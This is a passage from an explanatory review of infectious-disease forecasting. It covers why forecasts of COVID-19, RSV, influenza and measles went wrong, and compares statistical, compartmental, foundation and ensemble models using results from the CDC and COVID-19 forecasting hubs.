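| 14 | 14% of peak | 57% of peak |
| 28 | 0.04% of peak | 33% of peak |
| Total deaths after the peak | about 9 days at peak level | about 25 days at peak level |

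So even a forecast with the correct height and date of the peak would have missed nearly two-thirds of the later deaths in this example. IHME's procedure was somewhat more flexible because it combined 13 shifted copies of the curve, which allows a flatter top. But the decline accelerates again once the last copy has passed its peak.

IHME's curve forecast deaths fairly well over one week. *Effect of mitigation measures on the spreading of COVID-19 in hard-hit states* compared IHME's projections of total deaths on 27 April, made from data up to 20 April, with the actual totals in most US states. The average error was 10.7%, against 8.9% for the paper's own model. Errors in a running total look small because most of the total is already known. If a state's total deaths grew by a third during that week, a 10.7% error in the total means an error of about 43% in the new deaths.

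The curve's larger defect was its forecast for the summer, because deaths in a bell curve fall to zero and stay there regardless of what share of the population can still be infected. From 4 May until 26 May, IHME used a hybrid that fed the results of a curve fit into an SEIR model, according to *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*. IHME's third model replaced the fitted curve with splines, which are smooth curves with no fixed shape.

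### RSV after the restrictions

The same precautions suppressed other infections, with the opposite effect on S. In a normal year, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) causes an estimated 3.2 million hospital admissions and 118,200 deaths among children under five, according to *Transmission of paediatric respiratory syncytial virus and influenza*. RSV cases and admissions dropped in Australia, Chile and South Africa in the southern winter of 2020. Influenza fell too, and US influenza admissions reached 0.8 per 100,000 people, the lowest since 2005, according to *Trends in Hospitalization and Mortality for Influenza and Other Respiratory Viruses*.

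Births continued meanwhile, so the number of young children who had never been infected with RSV grew. Suppose a town has 1,000 births a year, and in a normal winter 1,500 children are susceptible at the start and 1,000 of them are infected. If one winter passes without an epidemic, 2,500 children are susceptible at the start of the next. Re is then 67% higher than usual at the same level of contact, so an epidemic can start in a month when transmission is normally too weak to sustain one. The case curve is almost flat during the winter without an epidemic, and a last-value baseline would forecast that it stays flat.

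*Low levels of respiratory syncytial virus activity in Europe*, written in mid-2021, used surveillance from 17 countries and suggested that the next epidemics could start outside the usual season and be larger than expected, but it gave no dates or sizes. France's epidemic had already arrived at least 12 weeks late and Iceland's at least 4 weeks late. The infected children in both countries were older than usual, as expected after a missed winter epidemic.

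England then had an unprecedented surge of RSV in the summer of 2021, followed by a quieter winter than expected, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2022–24*. The build-up of susceptible children explains the surge. Depletion of susceptible children can explain the quieter winter, because the summer epidemic had already infected many who would otherwise have caught the virus that winter. Candidate curves based on past winters, like those Brooks and colleagues used for influenza, would not have included a summer epidemic.

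Epidemics did not return to their old cycle after one wave. *Differential impact of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions on the epidemiological dynamics* describes another large, early surge across the northern hemisphere in 2022–23 and notes that simple models reproduce this pattern through the build-up of children who had not yet had a first infection. Those models still need the date when contacts resume, which depended on political decisions.

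### Omicron's rise and peak

Omicron raised susceptibility much faster, spreading worldwide in late 2021 and infecting many people whom vaccination or earlier infection had protected against Delta. Forecasts did badly almost everywhere. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. While Omicron was growing, fewer than half of the observed case counts fell inside the 95% prediction intervals, as had happened when the winter 2020 and Delta waves grew. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* shows that England's official combined projections of admissions scored worst on 5 January 2022, even though they looked only two weeks ahead. In *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, a more recent test, errors were also largest during Omicron and the first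 months of the pandemic.

Forecasts could go wrong quickly, as in Massachusetts. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* examined forecasts made there on 3 January 2022, when the state was averaging 18,031 cases a day, four times as many as three weeks earlier.

| Daily cases in Massachusetts | Number |
|---|---|
| 3 January, when the forecast was made | 18,031 |
| 8 January, the actual peak | 23,204 |
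| 31 January, median forecast | 83,520 |
| 31 January, 80% interval | 52,472–138,315 |
| 31 January, actual | 4,726 |

The forecast's median was almost 18 times too high, while repeating the 3 January figure would have been less than 4 times too high. A second forecast, which used cases by report date instead of test date, predicted a nearly flat line at about 20,000, so it was also more accurate than the first.

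A rough count of susceptible people would have exposed the problem. If cases had climbed steadily to the forecast level, Massachusetts would have recorded about 1.2 million cases in four weeks, or 17% of its 7 million residents. If testing found one infection in four, about two-thirds of the state would have caught the virus in January.

Yet models that counted susceptible people also failed. In *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*, Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026) evaluated their weekly forecasts for the Australian government. Their ensemble combined two stochastic SEIR-type models, a branching process model (which simulates chains of infection), and an autoregression trained on case data from many countries. During the first Omicron wave, caused by the BA.1 subvariant, the forecasts were first too low and then too high, and their intervals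 were too narrow. They consistently put the peak about two weeks too late.

Moss and colleagues give three partial explanations. The mechanistic models did not allow for the large loss of vaccine protection, the share of infections that testing detected changed rapidly, and school holidays reduced mixing. Relaxing the models' assumptions about immunity and detection did not correct the forecast date of the peak, so a better estimate of immune escape would probably not have been enough to fix the error. The forecasts were still of some use to governments, which learned that cases should start to fall within weeks while food supply chains were failing because so many workers were ill.

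The same group did much better with the next change. On 11 June 2022, it reported forecasts of falling cases in every state and territory, in line with the recent trend. Five days later, it received genomic data from New South Wales that showed how fast the subvariant BA.5 was displacing its predecessors. After the group added BA.5's transmission advantage to the mechanistic models, the models forecast a rise everywhere, although total cases showed no sign of one. Cases began to climb later in June and peaked in July.

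The totals were no help because they can keep falling while a new variant grows. Suppose there are 1,000 cases a day, and 100 of them are a new variant that grows at 5% a day while the older ones shrink at 4%. The total falls for about three weeks, to around 670, and is back near 1,000 after six weeks. A forecaster who sees only the total has just a falling curve to extrapolate for those first three weeks. Genome sequencing shows the new variant's share rising from the first week. It cannot show whether the variant is more contagious or evades more immunity, which doesn't matter for forecasting the next few weeks but does matter for forecasting how many people will eventually be infected.

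### The drifted influenza strain of 2025–26

A new branch of the influenza A/H3N2 virus, subclade K, rose from under 1% of H3N2 viruses in Europe in early July 2025 to 94% by mid-December. In laboratory tests, antibodies from ferrets exposed to the vaccine strains reacted weakly to it, which suggested that it could evade much existing immunity. England's flu season also started unusually early, and many experts feared a severe winter.

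Hay, Alahakoon and colleagues (2026) found in *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season* that growth was fastest around the start of October, at least seven weeks earlier in the season than in any other year they examined since 2011, excluding the pandemic. The speed of growth was ordinary, with Re peaking at an estimated 1.49, compared with 1.53 in 2014–15 and 1.33 in 2022–23.

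They also built an age-structured SIR model of England, adjusted it by hand to resemble 2022–23 and changed one assumption at a time. The baseline epidemic infects 16.2% of people and peaks on 26 December.

| Change from the baseline | People infected, relative to baseline | Height of peak, relative to baseline | Date of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% fewer immune people | 1.32 | 1.23 | 12 December |
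| 10% fewer immune people | 1.54 | 1.39 | 5 December |
| 20% fewer immune people | 1.89 | 1.94 | 14 November |
| R0 of 2.2 instead of 1.9 | 1.22 | 1.04 | 5 December |
| Epidemic begins 1 August, not 10 September | 1.00 | 0.63 | 19 December |

Hay and colleagues presented an early version of this work to the UK health department in November 2025. They judged that, if nothing else had changed, immune escape had lowered population immunity by no more than about 10%, because a larger loss would have caused a very large epidemic that peaked in November. Surveillance up to the end of March 2026 showed a lower peak than in 2022–23. This resembles the early-start scenario in the last row more than any immune-escape scenario. However, Hay and colleagues caution that many combinations of parameters fit and that case data cannot separate the effects of R0 and immune escape.

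The table also shows how sensitive an influenza forecast is to S. In an evenly mixed population with an R0 of 1.9, an epidemic infects 16.2% of people if S starts at about 61%, which makes Re only 1.16. If 5% of the immune people become susceptible, S rises to 63%, a change that few antibody surveys could detect reliably. The epidemic then infects about a fifth more people because Re was already so close to 1. Age differences and school holidays make the effect larger in Hay and colleagues' model.

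The antibody results overstated the loss of protection. *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* confirmed that ferret antibodies reacted weakly, but found that vaccination still prevented 72–75% of emergency visits and hospital admissions for influenza in children and 32–39% in adults, both within the usual range. Public Health Scotland's review, by Makhoul, Wilson and colleagues (2026), is titled *The 'super flu' that wasn't*.

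### Measles and falling vaccination

Vaccination had eliminated measles from the United States by 2000, meaning that imported cases no longer started chains of infection lasting a year or more. *The 2025 United States Measles Crisis* reports that the share of kindergarten children with both vaccine doses fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.7% in 2023–24. The share without both doses therefore grew by about half, from 4.8% to 7.3%.

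Kiang, Bubar and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Reemergence of Vaccine-Eliminated Infectious Diseases Under Declining Vaccination in the US*, simulated 25 years of importation and spread in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. At existing vaccination rates, measles became endemic again in 83% of simulations, after 20.9 years on average.

| Vaccination against measles | Projected US cases over 25 years | 95% interval |
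|---|---|---|
| 5% higher | 5,800 | 3,100–19,400 |
| Unchanged | 851,300 | 381,300–1.3 million |
| 10% lower | 11.1 million | 10.1–12.1 million |
| 50% lower | 51.2 million | 49.7–52.5 million |

The steep differences between the rows are expected from the herd immunity threshold, because a small change in coverage can determine whether Re is above or below 1.

Endemic measles returned much sooner. When the study appeared in April 2025, an outbreak centred on Texas had reached 800 cases (CIDRAP, *'On the precipice of disaster'*). It had begun with two imported infections and eventually spread to 45 states. The country confirmed 2,288 cases in 2025 (CIDRAP, *US 'highly likely' to lose measles elimination status this fall, analysis warns*, 2026) and more than 5,400 by mid-November 2026 (CBS News, *The U.S. has lost measles elimination status*, 2026). On 17 November, the Pan American Health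 Organization withdrew the elimination status of the United States, Mexico and Bolivia after its commission found endemic transmission in all three (Contagion Live, *It's Official*, 2026). The imported share of cases fell from about 40% in 2001–11 to 6% in early 2026 (CIDRAP, *Call it what it is*, 2026).

This does not refute the simulations outright. The 20.9 years is an average, so an earlier return is possible, and a year of unbroken transmission can occur without the large epidemics that account for most of the simulated cases. But the United States has recorded about 7,700 cases in two years, more than the central projection for 25 years under higher vaccination. The model's inputs were also optimistic. Kiang told Stanford Medicine (2025) that using average vaccination levels from 2004 to 2023, which include the better years before the recent decline, was conservative. The model also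 left out spread between states.

State averages also hide local differences in vaccination coverage. *Modeling the Impact of MMR Vaccination Strategies on Measles Outbreaks in Texas* gives kindergarten coverage for the state and for Gaines County. The last column below assumes that R0 is 15, every vaccinated child is immune, and children mix only within groups with the same coverage.

| Kindergarten children | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated | Re |
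|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2019–20 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0.7 |
| United States, 2023–24 | 92.7% | 7.3% | 1.1 |
| Texas, 2024–25 | 94.3% | 5.7% | 0.9 |
| Gaines County, 2024–25 | 82.0% | 18.0% | 2.7 |

At Texas's average vaccination rate, an outbreak would die out, but in Gaines County each case would infect nearly three other children. A model that assumes unvaccinated people are spread evenly across a state will therefore tend to predict that measles returns later than it does. KFF's *Measles Elimination Status* also attributes the continuing spread to cuts in public health funding and staff and to mixed messages from federal officials, changes that vaccination records from before 2024 could not have revealed.

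### Missing mechanism, wrong mechanism or unknown state

A better estimate of the susceptible population, S, would have fixed only some of these forecasts. IHME's curve had no term for S, and the Massachusetts forecast implied so many infections that depletion of susceptible people can hardly have limited it. Both forecasts lacked this mechanism, and the remedy is to add a transmission equation or at least a limit on how many people remain to infect.

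Early SIR projections of COVID-19 used the right value of S, the susceptible population, but assumed that contacts stayed fixed, so only depletion of susceptible people could stop the growth. A more precise S would not have corrected this. The measles simulations probably also had errors in model structure, because unvaccinated children live close together and the model did not allow outbreaks to spread between states. Their outdated vaccination rates were a separate error in the initial conditions.

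For subclade K, the SIR equations were adequate for ruling out extreme scenarios, but nobody knew how much immunity the virus evaded. In June 2022, one set of genomic data reversed the Australian forecasts within days, which shows how much a direct measurement can help when immune evasion is unknown. The same group's BA.1 forecasts overestimated vaccine protection and also missed changes in contact and testing.

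The Zika and RSV forecasts succeeded, but they were broad. Forecasters predicted that Zika cases would stay low after a huge epidemic and that RSV would return after a missed season, and a rough estimate of S is enough for that. They could not determine how many people remained susceptible in a particular town or on what date the next wave would begin.

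## Which kind of model has forecast more accurately?

No kind of model has been consistently more accurate when many models forecast the same numbers from the same data, as in CDC's influenza challenges and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. These comparisons are needed because a single epidemic can show how a model fails, but not whether another kind would usually do better. Statistical models did better than compartmental ones in the influenza challenges before the pandemic. In the first year of COVID-19, the ranking depended on how far ahead the models forecast, and recent influenza seasons show no consistent difference.

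### Influenza before COVID-19

Eleven teams entered 14 models in CDC's 2015–16 influenza forecasting challenge. Each week they forecast the share of US outpatient visits for influenza-like illness over the next four weeks, as well as the season's starting week, peak week and peak height. McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues scored the forecasts from 0 to 1 in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (2019). The score is roughly the average probability that a model gave to the correct answer, with near misses counted as correct. The table gives national scores. The historical average is a forecast based only on past seasons, and the ensemble is the plain average of the submitted forecasts.

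| Target | Median model | Ensemble | Historical average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week ahead | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| 2 weeks ahead | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 3 weeks ahead | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 4 weeks ahead | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Height of peak | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Week of peak | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

For forecasts more than one week ahead, the typical model did no better than a forecast that ignored the current season. Statistical models generally scored higher than mechanistic ones, and the difference was statistically significant for the week of the peak and for forecasts two to four weeks ahead. Only three models beat the historical average at four weeks, and all three were statistical. However, McGowan and colleagues counted any model without transmission equations as statistical, including one of these three that pooled the predictions of many individual people. That model also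 had the highest average score for short-term forecasts.

Kandula, Yamana and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness*, compared three of their own methods during the 2016–17 season. The first was a compartmental model in which immunity wanes and transmission depends on humidity. It was combined with a Kalman filter, which ran 300 simulated epidemics in parallel and, after each new observation, adjusted their parameters and their numbers of susceptible and infectious people to fit the data better. The second, a statistical method, took a weighted average of the past seasons that best matched the current one. The third combined eight models, six compartmental and two statistical, weighted by their accuracy in earlier seasons.

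The combination had the best overall accuracy across seven targets, in ten regions and the country as a whole. During the season, the compartmental models ran out of susceptible people in regions with large outbreaks while illness was still rising, and the team had to increase the number by hand. A model can run out too early if it assumes that each recorded case represents more infections than it really does, or if it counts visits for other infections with similar symptoms as influenza.

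Kandula and colleagues note that statistical models tend to lose their advantage when a season departs from the usual pattern. This is unsurprising for models built from past curves, and it means the result of a comparison depends partly on which seasons it covers. ContagionLive's *Flu Forecasting Models Consistently More Accurate Than Historical Baseline Models*, a news report on a comparison over several seasons, says the researchers found no substantial difference between mechanistic and statistical models.

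### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

*A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Epidemiological Models* (Yogurtcu, Rodriguez Messan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 63 of the hub's models and scored their national forecasts of cases and deaths up to January 2021. About 54% of the models used SIR-type equations and 43% used statistical methods. Neither category was clearly more accurate, and the models missed the abrupt changes in case numbers in July and November 2020.

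Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) found a clearer pattern in *Enhancing long-term forecasting* by separating short forecasts from long ones. They analysed 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths, made by 61 models between April 2020 and March 2021 for 1 to 20 weeks ahead. They compared each model's error with that of a baseline that repeats the last observed value, for the same place, date and horizon.

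Up to about four or five weeks ahead, statistical and machine-learning models had smaller errors on average than most compartmental models. At longer horizons the order reversed. A small group of compartmental models did best at both short and long horizons. Unlike the others, their teams reset the model's state before each forecast.

Resetting matters because a compartmental model that fits the whole epidemic reasonably well can still be wrong about today. If the simulation has 50 deaths a day on the forecast date and the actual figure is 80, all its forecasts will be 37.5% too low, even if its growth rate is exactly right. To reset the state, a team adjusts the numbers of infectious and susceptible people until the simulation matches the latest data, then runs it forward. Kandula and colleagues' filter did this with every new observation. Statistical models get the same benefit automatically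 because recent counts are their inputs.

This probably explains much of the short-range advantage of data-driven models, but the evidence is limited. Only 9% of the models reset their state, and Rahmandad and colleagues caution that the practice may also be a sign of a more sophisticated team. *Data Assimilation Substitutes for Biological Complexity in Hybrid Influenza Forecasting Models* supports the same explanation. It tests hybrid models on eight influenza seasons in North Carolina and concludes that keeping a model close to the data can substitute for extra biological detail.

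Rahmandad and colleagues also found that the better long-range models accounted in some way for how people and governments would respond. The IHME model's projections, for example, included restrictions wherever daily deaths were heading above 8 per million people. As in the behavioural models of the first wave, such responses push Re back towards 1 from above or below, so both growth and decline slow.

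To test these features, Rahmandad and colleagues built a deliberately simple model called SEIRb. It has four compartments, resets its state once before each projection, includes an effect of weather, and lets transmission fall when the recent risk of death rises and recover when the risk declines. Its accuracy up to 20 weeks ahead was comparable to that of the best models on the hub. However, they chose its features after seeing which ones had worked in the same period, an advantage the hub's teams did not have.

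Most hub forecasts were for less than four weeks ahead, so a long-range advantage for transmission equations would hardly affect the overall scores that Yogurtcu and colleagues compared. Yogurtcu and colleagues also put compartmental models that reset their state in the same categories as those that did not. The two studies therefore do not conflict, but neither provides much evidence about shifts in immunity. Rahmandad and colleagues stopped at March 2021 because mass vaccination and new variants would have needed a separate study, and SEIRb omits vaccination, new variants and waning immunity.

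### Influenza seasons since 2021

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* covers ten seasons between 2014–15 and 2024–25. In the earlier seasons, when the main target was visits for influenza-like illness, statistical models were generally more accurate than mechanistic and machine-learning models. After the pandemic, CDC changed the main target to hospital admissions with confirmed influenza, and no type of model was consistently more accurate in those seasons.

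One possible reason is that the admissions record is shorter. For the older target, Kandula and colleagues' statistical method could draw on national and regional curves going back to 1997. The admissions data began in 2020, during a pandemic that disrupted the normal influenza season, so models that rely on past seasons had much less data to learn from. The categories have also become harder to tell apart. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* classified models by words in their descriptions. It labeled a model mechanistic if the description included "SEIR" or "renewal", and artificial intelligence and machine learning if it included "Bayesian" or "neural". A compartmental model fitted by Bayesian methods would get both labels.

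The table compares the models with the last-value baseline. The figures for the first two seasons come from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*.

| Season | Models scored | Beat the baseline | Rank of CDC's ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 23 | 6 | 2nd |
| 2022–23 | 18 | 12 | 5th |
| 2023–24 | 28 | 19 | 2nd |
| 2025–26 | 39 | 12 in every jurisdiction | 7th |

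The last row uses a stricter test than the others, because a model could be less accurate than the baseline in one small state and still be more accurate on average. Even so, in some seasons many teams' complex models were less accurate than a forecast that repeated last week's number.

The most accurate model changes from year to year. In 2023–24, only a University of Massachusetts model that combined several sources of data beat the ensemble. In 2024–25, PSI-PROF had the best average weighted interval score on influenza, 128.6, about 9% lower than the ensemble's 140.8, according to the *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University. A team's experience seems to matter at least as much as the type of model it uses. The ten-season analysis found that teams forecast more accurately the longer they had taken part, and the association was statistically significant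 in four seasons. Models from returning teams also did significantly better than those from newcomers in 2015–16.

### General-purpose time-series models

Some of the strongest data-driven forecasters now have no connection with epidemiology. Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM are foundation models, large networks trained on many time series from many fields. They can forecast a new series without further training.

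*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 data-driven models on 40 public datasets covering eight diseases, including measles, influenza and dengue. The longest forecasts looked 30 days ahead for daily data, 12 weeks for weekly data and 24 months for monthly data. TimesFM and Chronos-2 had the lowest typical errors at every horizon. Their lead was clearest at the longest horizon, where TimesFM's average rank was 2.21 out of 15. The baseline that repeats the last observed value had the highest typical error at every horizon.

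The two foundation models did less well on mosquito-borne diseases, whose outbreaks are more irregular, and on short records that were mostly zeros. On some of these, simpler methods such as random forests, which average many decision trees, did better. The comparison also favoured the foundation models in some ways. Panja and colleagues left the other networks at their default settings and acknowledge that tuning could improve those networks. All the series are public and end by May 2024, so the foundation models may have seen some of them during pre-training. The comparison included no compartmental models.

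In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test by comparing their model of the same name with the ensemble of RespiCast, the European hub for respiratory disease forecasts. The ensemble's members include both SEIR and statistical models. The test covered influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection in 31 countries, with 67 forecast windows between October 2024 and January 2026. Chronos-2 was competitive with the ensemble one week ahead and significantly better at longer horizons, especially for acute respiratory infection. It did better still when it forecast all the countries together, since a rise in one country can help predict what happens in another.

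This result is notable because Chronos-2 has no variable for the number of susceptible people. But Ansari and colleagues ran it retrospectively, whereas the hub's teams had to submit forecasts in real time, using figures that health agencies later revised. Kandula and colleagues found that such temporary reporting errors made all three of their methods considerably less accurate. If Chronos-2 received the revised figures, some of its lead came from better data.

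In *IDOBE*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) split a century of surveillance records into 10,799 separate outbreaks of 13 diseases and tested forecasts from 11 data-driven models one to four weeks ahead. They fitted two classical statistical methods, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, to each outbreak as it unfolded. They trained nine neural networks on 60% of the outbreaks and tested them on others. The table gives the weighted interval score divided by the actual number of cases.

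| Model | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Exponential smoothing | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Simple feed-forward network | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| N-BEATS (a deeper feed-forward network) | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Exponential smoothing, which extends the recent level and trend, did best before the peak, and the transformer did best after it. This makes sense because the recent trend usually continues before the peak, while a network trained on thousands of complete outbreaks can learn that they decline. Brooks and colleagues applied the same idea on a much smaller scale when they drew candidate curves from past influenza seasons.

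The scores probably overstate the networks' accuracy. Adiga and colleagues assigned outbreaks to training and testing at random, so a network could train on one state's measles epidemic and then forecast a neighboring state's epidemic from the same year. Their method also cuts the record at the low points between waves, which nobody can locate in advance. An average error several times larger than the true count suggests that weeks with very few cases dominate the score.

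These results seem to conflict with those of the developers of Mantis, who found that general time-series models were not competitive. *Reservoir (2026)* describes Mantis as a disease-forecasting foundation model trained entirely on simulated data. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes (2025)* similarly reports that CAPE, a network pre-trained partly on simulated epidemics, had lower errors than general foundation models.

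Much of the conflict comes from differences in which models were compared. In EpiCastBench, the general models beat networks that learned each disease from a single dataset. Panja and colleagues leave models with built-in epidemiology for future work. Chronos-2 could therefore forecast better than an ordinary neural network but worse than a specialised one. The general models have also improved, and both specialist papers first appeared before Amazon released Chronos-2 in October 2025. Newer general models cannot be the whole explanation, because the older TimesFM, which forecasts each series separately, did about as well as Chronos-2 in EpiCastBench.

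The general models' lead in EpiCastBench was largest for long forecasts and long records, so a test with shorter ones would favour them less. Knowledge of how epidemics usually behave should help most with a new disease, which has only a short record. Chronos-2, Mantis and CAPE each did well in tests reported by their own developers, but nobody has yet compared all three in the same live forecasting season, which would be a much better test.

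The result of a comparison can depend as much on the baseline as on the models. The last-value forecast was the worst method in EpiCastBench, but it did better elsewhere. *An empirical evaluation of mathematical, machine learning, and hybrid modeling approaches* (Satwani and Mishra, 2026) compared it with an SEIR model, two hybrids and a random forest on COVID-19 in India, the United States, Italy and Japan over 223 days. The last-value forecast had significantly lower errors than all of them in all four countries, and none of the models predicted a new wave. A last-value forecast does badly where counts dip every weekend or rise every winter, because it repeats a Sunday figure on Monday and a summer figure in winter. It does well where a series has no regular pattern that a model could learn.

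### Why an average often beats its members

Averaging helps because models make different mistakes, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose hospital admissions have just peaked. One model extends the recent trend and forecasts too many admissions. A compartmental model that assumes too many past infections usually forecasts too few admissions.

| Week | Actual admissions | Trend model | Compartmental model | Average of the two |
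|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 120 | 70 | 95 |
| 2 | 75 | 95 | 85 | 90 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Mean error | | 20 | 17 | 8 |

In weeks 1 and 3, one forecast is too high and the other too low, and their average is closer to the truth than either. In week 2 both are too high, so the average is more accurate than the worse forecast but less accurate than the better one. In general, the average of two forecasts beats both when they err in opposite directions and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. The average is never less accurate than the worse forecast.

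With more models, the gain depends on how closely their errors move together. If N models are equally accurate and unbiased, and each pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the typical error of the average is the error of a single model multiplied by

√((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measured this correlation for case forecasts on the COVID-19 Forecast Hub and found an average of about 0.6. When they grouped similar models into four clusters, the average correlation within a cluster was 0.91. In effect, the hub's dozens of models produced only a few distinct forecasts. They attribute this to teams using similar methods and the same surveillance data, and to a system that rewards each model for its own accuracy but not for adding new information.

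From April 2020 to November 2021, the median model's error on the hub's death forecasts was 13% lower than the last-value baseline's.

| Number of models | Correlation between errors | Error of the average, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 28 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 28 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

The real ensemble of 28 models scored 0.66, close to the 0.68 in the table, although the match is rough because the correlation comes from case forecasts and the errors from death forecasts. The best single model scored 0.67. On these figures, two models with independent errors would have done better than 28 similar ones, and adding hundreds more of the same kind would have gained almost nothing. (Dudley and Eisenberg's own example overstates the possible gain. It divides the error of 28 independent models by 28, but the error falls with the square root of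 the number, so a starting error of 0.95 would drop to 0.18 and not to 0.03.)

The main argument for keeping both kinds of model in an ensemble, even if one is less accurate on its own, is that a model that tracks susceptible people can be wrong at different times from one that extends the curve. Combining them does not help when all the models make the same error. For example, if a new variant has just appeared and none of the models has sequencing data, all their forecasts will be too low, and so will the average.

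Ensembles are also useful because nobody knows before a season which model will forecast it best. CDC's ensemble takes the median of the submitted forecasts, so one extreme forecast has little effect. The ensemble ranked between second and seventh in the four seasons above, while the top-ranked model kept changing.

### What average scores hide

Health agencies need forecasts most when the trend is about to change, but those weeks are a small part of any season. Suppose a forecasting hub gives equal weight to 30 weeks, 4 of which fall around a turning point. Model A's error is 0.8 times the baseline's in the quiet weeks and 1.5 times in the turning weeks, while model B's is 0.95 times and 0.6 times. A ranks higher because its average is 0.89 and B's is 0.90, although a hospital would be much better off with B.

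Forecasts in all the hubs tended to fail when the epidemic changed direction. In 2015–16, scores for short-term forecasts dropped around the weeks when the national curve turned. In 2023–24, the 50% interval of CDC's ensemble missed the rise in November and the fall in January. The share of outcomes that fell inside the models' intervals was lowest in the peak week, even though the ensemble ranked second over the season. The European test of Chronos-2 has 67 windows in about 67 weeks, so it appears to include the summer of 2025, and respiratory infections are usually few and steady in summer. Adiga and colleagues acknowledge that cutting records into single waves leaves out changes caused by policy or by the evolution of the virus. A benchmark built from single waves can test whether a model predicts that a wave will end, but not whether it detects a change in immunity.

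A separate analysis of turning points by Rahmandad and colleagues suggests that the advantage of mechanistic models grows faster with the forecast horizon when deaths change direction after a peak or a dip. This fits the purpose of the models' equations, which is to represent what makes an epidemic rise and fall, but the data come from the same first year of COVID-19, when changes in contact drove many of the turns.

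Short horizons also hide the value of counting susceptible people, because they don't test whether a model gets the later decline right. In the 2025–26 season, the forecasts covered the current week and the next two, according to CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 11, 2026* (2026). S matters little over that time in a simple influenza epidemic with an R0 of 1.9 and an initial S of 61%, as in the example for England, and an infectious period of three days. About 1.5% of the population catches influenza in the peak week. Two weeks after the peak, new infections have dropped by about 13%, so a last-value forecast made at the peak is only 15% too high. Six weeks after the peak, they have dropped by about 65%, and the same forecast is almost three times the actual number.

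Finally, a hub scores the forecasts that teams submit, and people often change a model or its output during a season. Besides adding susceptible people, Kandula and colleagues narrowed the intervals of their statistical and combined forecasts after noticing they were unrealistically wide. They also removed probability from outcomes that had become impossible, such as a peak lower than one already observed. They later reran the season without the changes they had made during it, and concluded from the comparison that experts have information the models do not capture.

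Delphi's group also kept adjusting its influenza model. Delphi's *season summary 2025 presentation* lists a plain average of three models on 21 November 2024, a different combination six days later and another change on 11 December. Such changes are sensible if the aim is a good forecast, but they make it hard to attribute a score to a class of model. If someone increases the susceptible pool in a compartmental model in January, for example, its forecasts partly reflect human judgment. The retrospective benchmarks avoid this problem but have so far left out compartmental models.

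## How can neural networks and compartmental equations be joined?

Modellers build hybrid models hoping to combine the short-range accuracy of data-driven models with the longer-range accuracy of the best compartmental ones. Hybrid designs differ in how strictly a forecast must follow the compartmental equations. In the loosest, records of past epidemics can outweigh the equations' predictions. In the strictest, every forecast is a solution of the equations, and a neural network supplies only the rates.

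A neural network with no epidemic equations can fail to forecast even the simplest epidemic. Su and colleagues simulated an SIR epidemic and trained two neural ODEs, networks that learn how fast each quantity changes, on the first 20% of it. They gave the networks S, I and R and required the three shares to add up to 1 and never fall below zero. Both networks matched the training period almost exactly but failed to predict the rest of the epidemic. Training one of them to reconstruct the previous five steps as well as predict the next five did not help. Göring and colleagues' theorem suggests that the networks failed because many different rules fit the early data equally well and diverge afterwards.

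### Weighting simulations by past seasons

One way to use past epidemics is to run an SIR model many times and keep the simulations that resemble them. Andronico, Paireau and Cauchemez (2024) did this with a particle filter in *Integrating information from historical data into mechanistic models for influenza forecasting*. The filter runs 10,000 simulated epidemics, or particles, each with its own values of S, I and R0. At the start of a season, it draws the immune share of the population at random between 0 and 30%, and R0 between 0.1 and 2. After each weekly report of influenza-like illness, it gives more weight to the particles closest to the reported figure. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to these weights, which duplicates the closest matches and drops the others.

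An ordinary particle filter stops weighting on the forecast date, because it has no later reports to compare with, and simply runs the particles forward. Andronico and colleagues continue the weighting into the future, using past seasons in place of reports. In their better version, a particle that forecasts incidence z in a given calendar week receives

weight = normal density at z, with mean m and standard deviation α × s

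where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of incidence in that calendar week in past seasons. They chose α, which sets how far a forecast may stray from the average, by testing values on the training seasons. They call the method heuristic because they did not derive it from probability theory.

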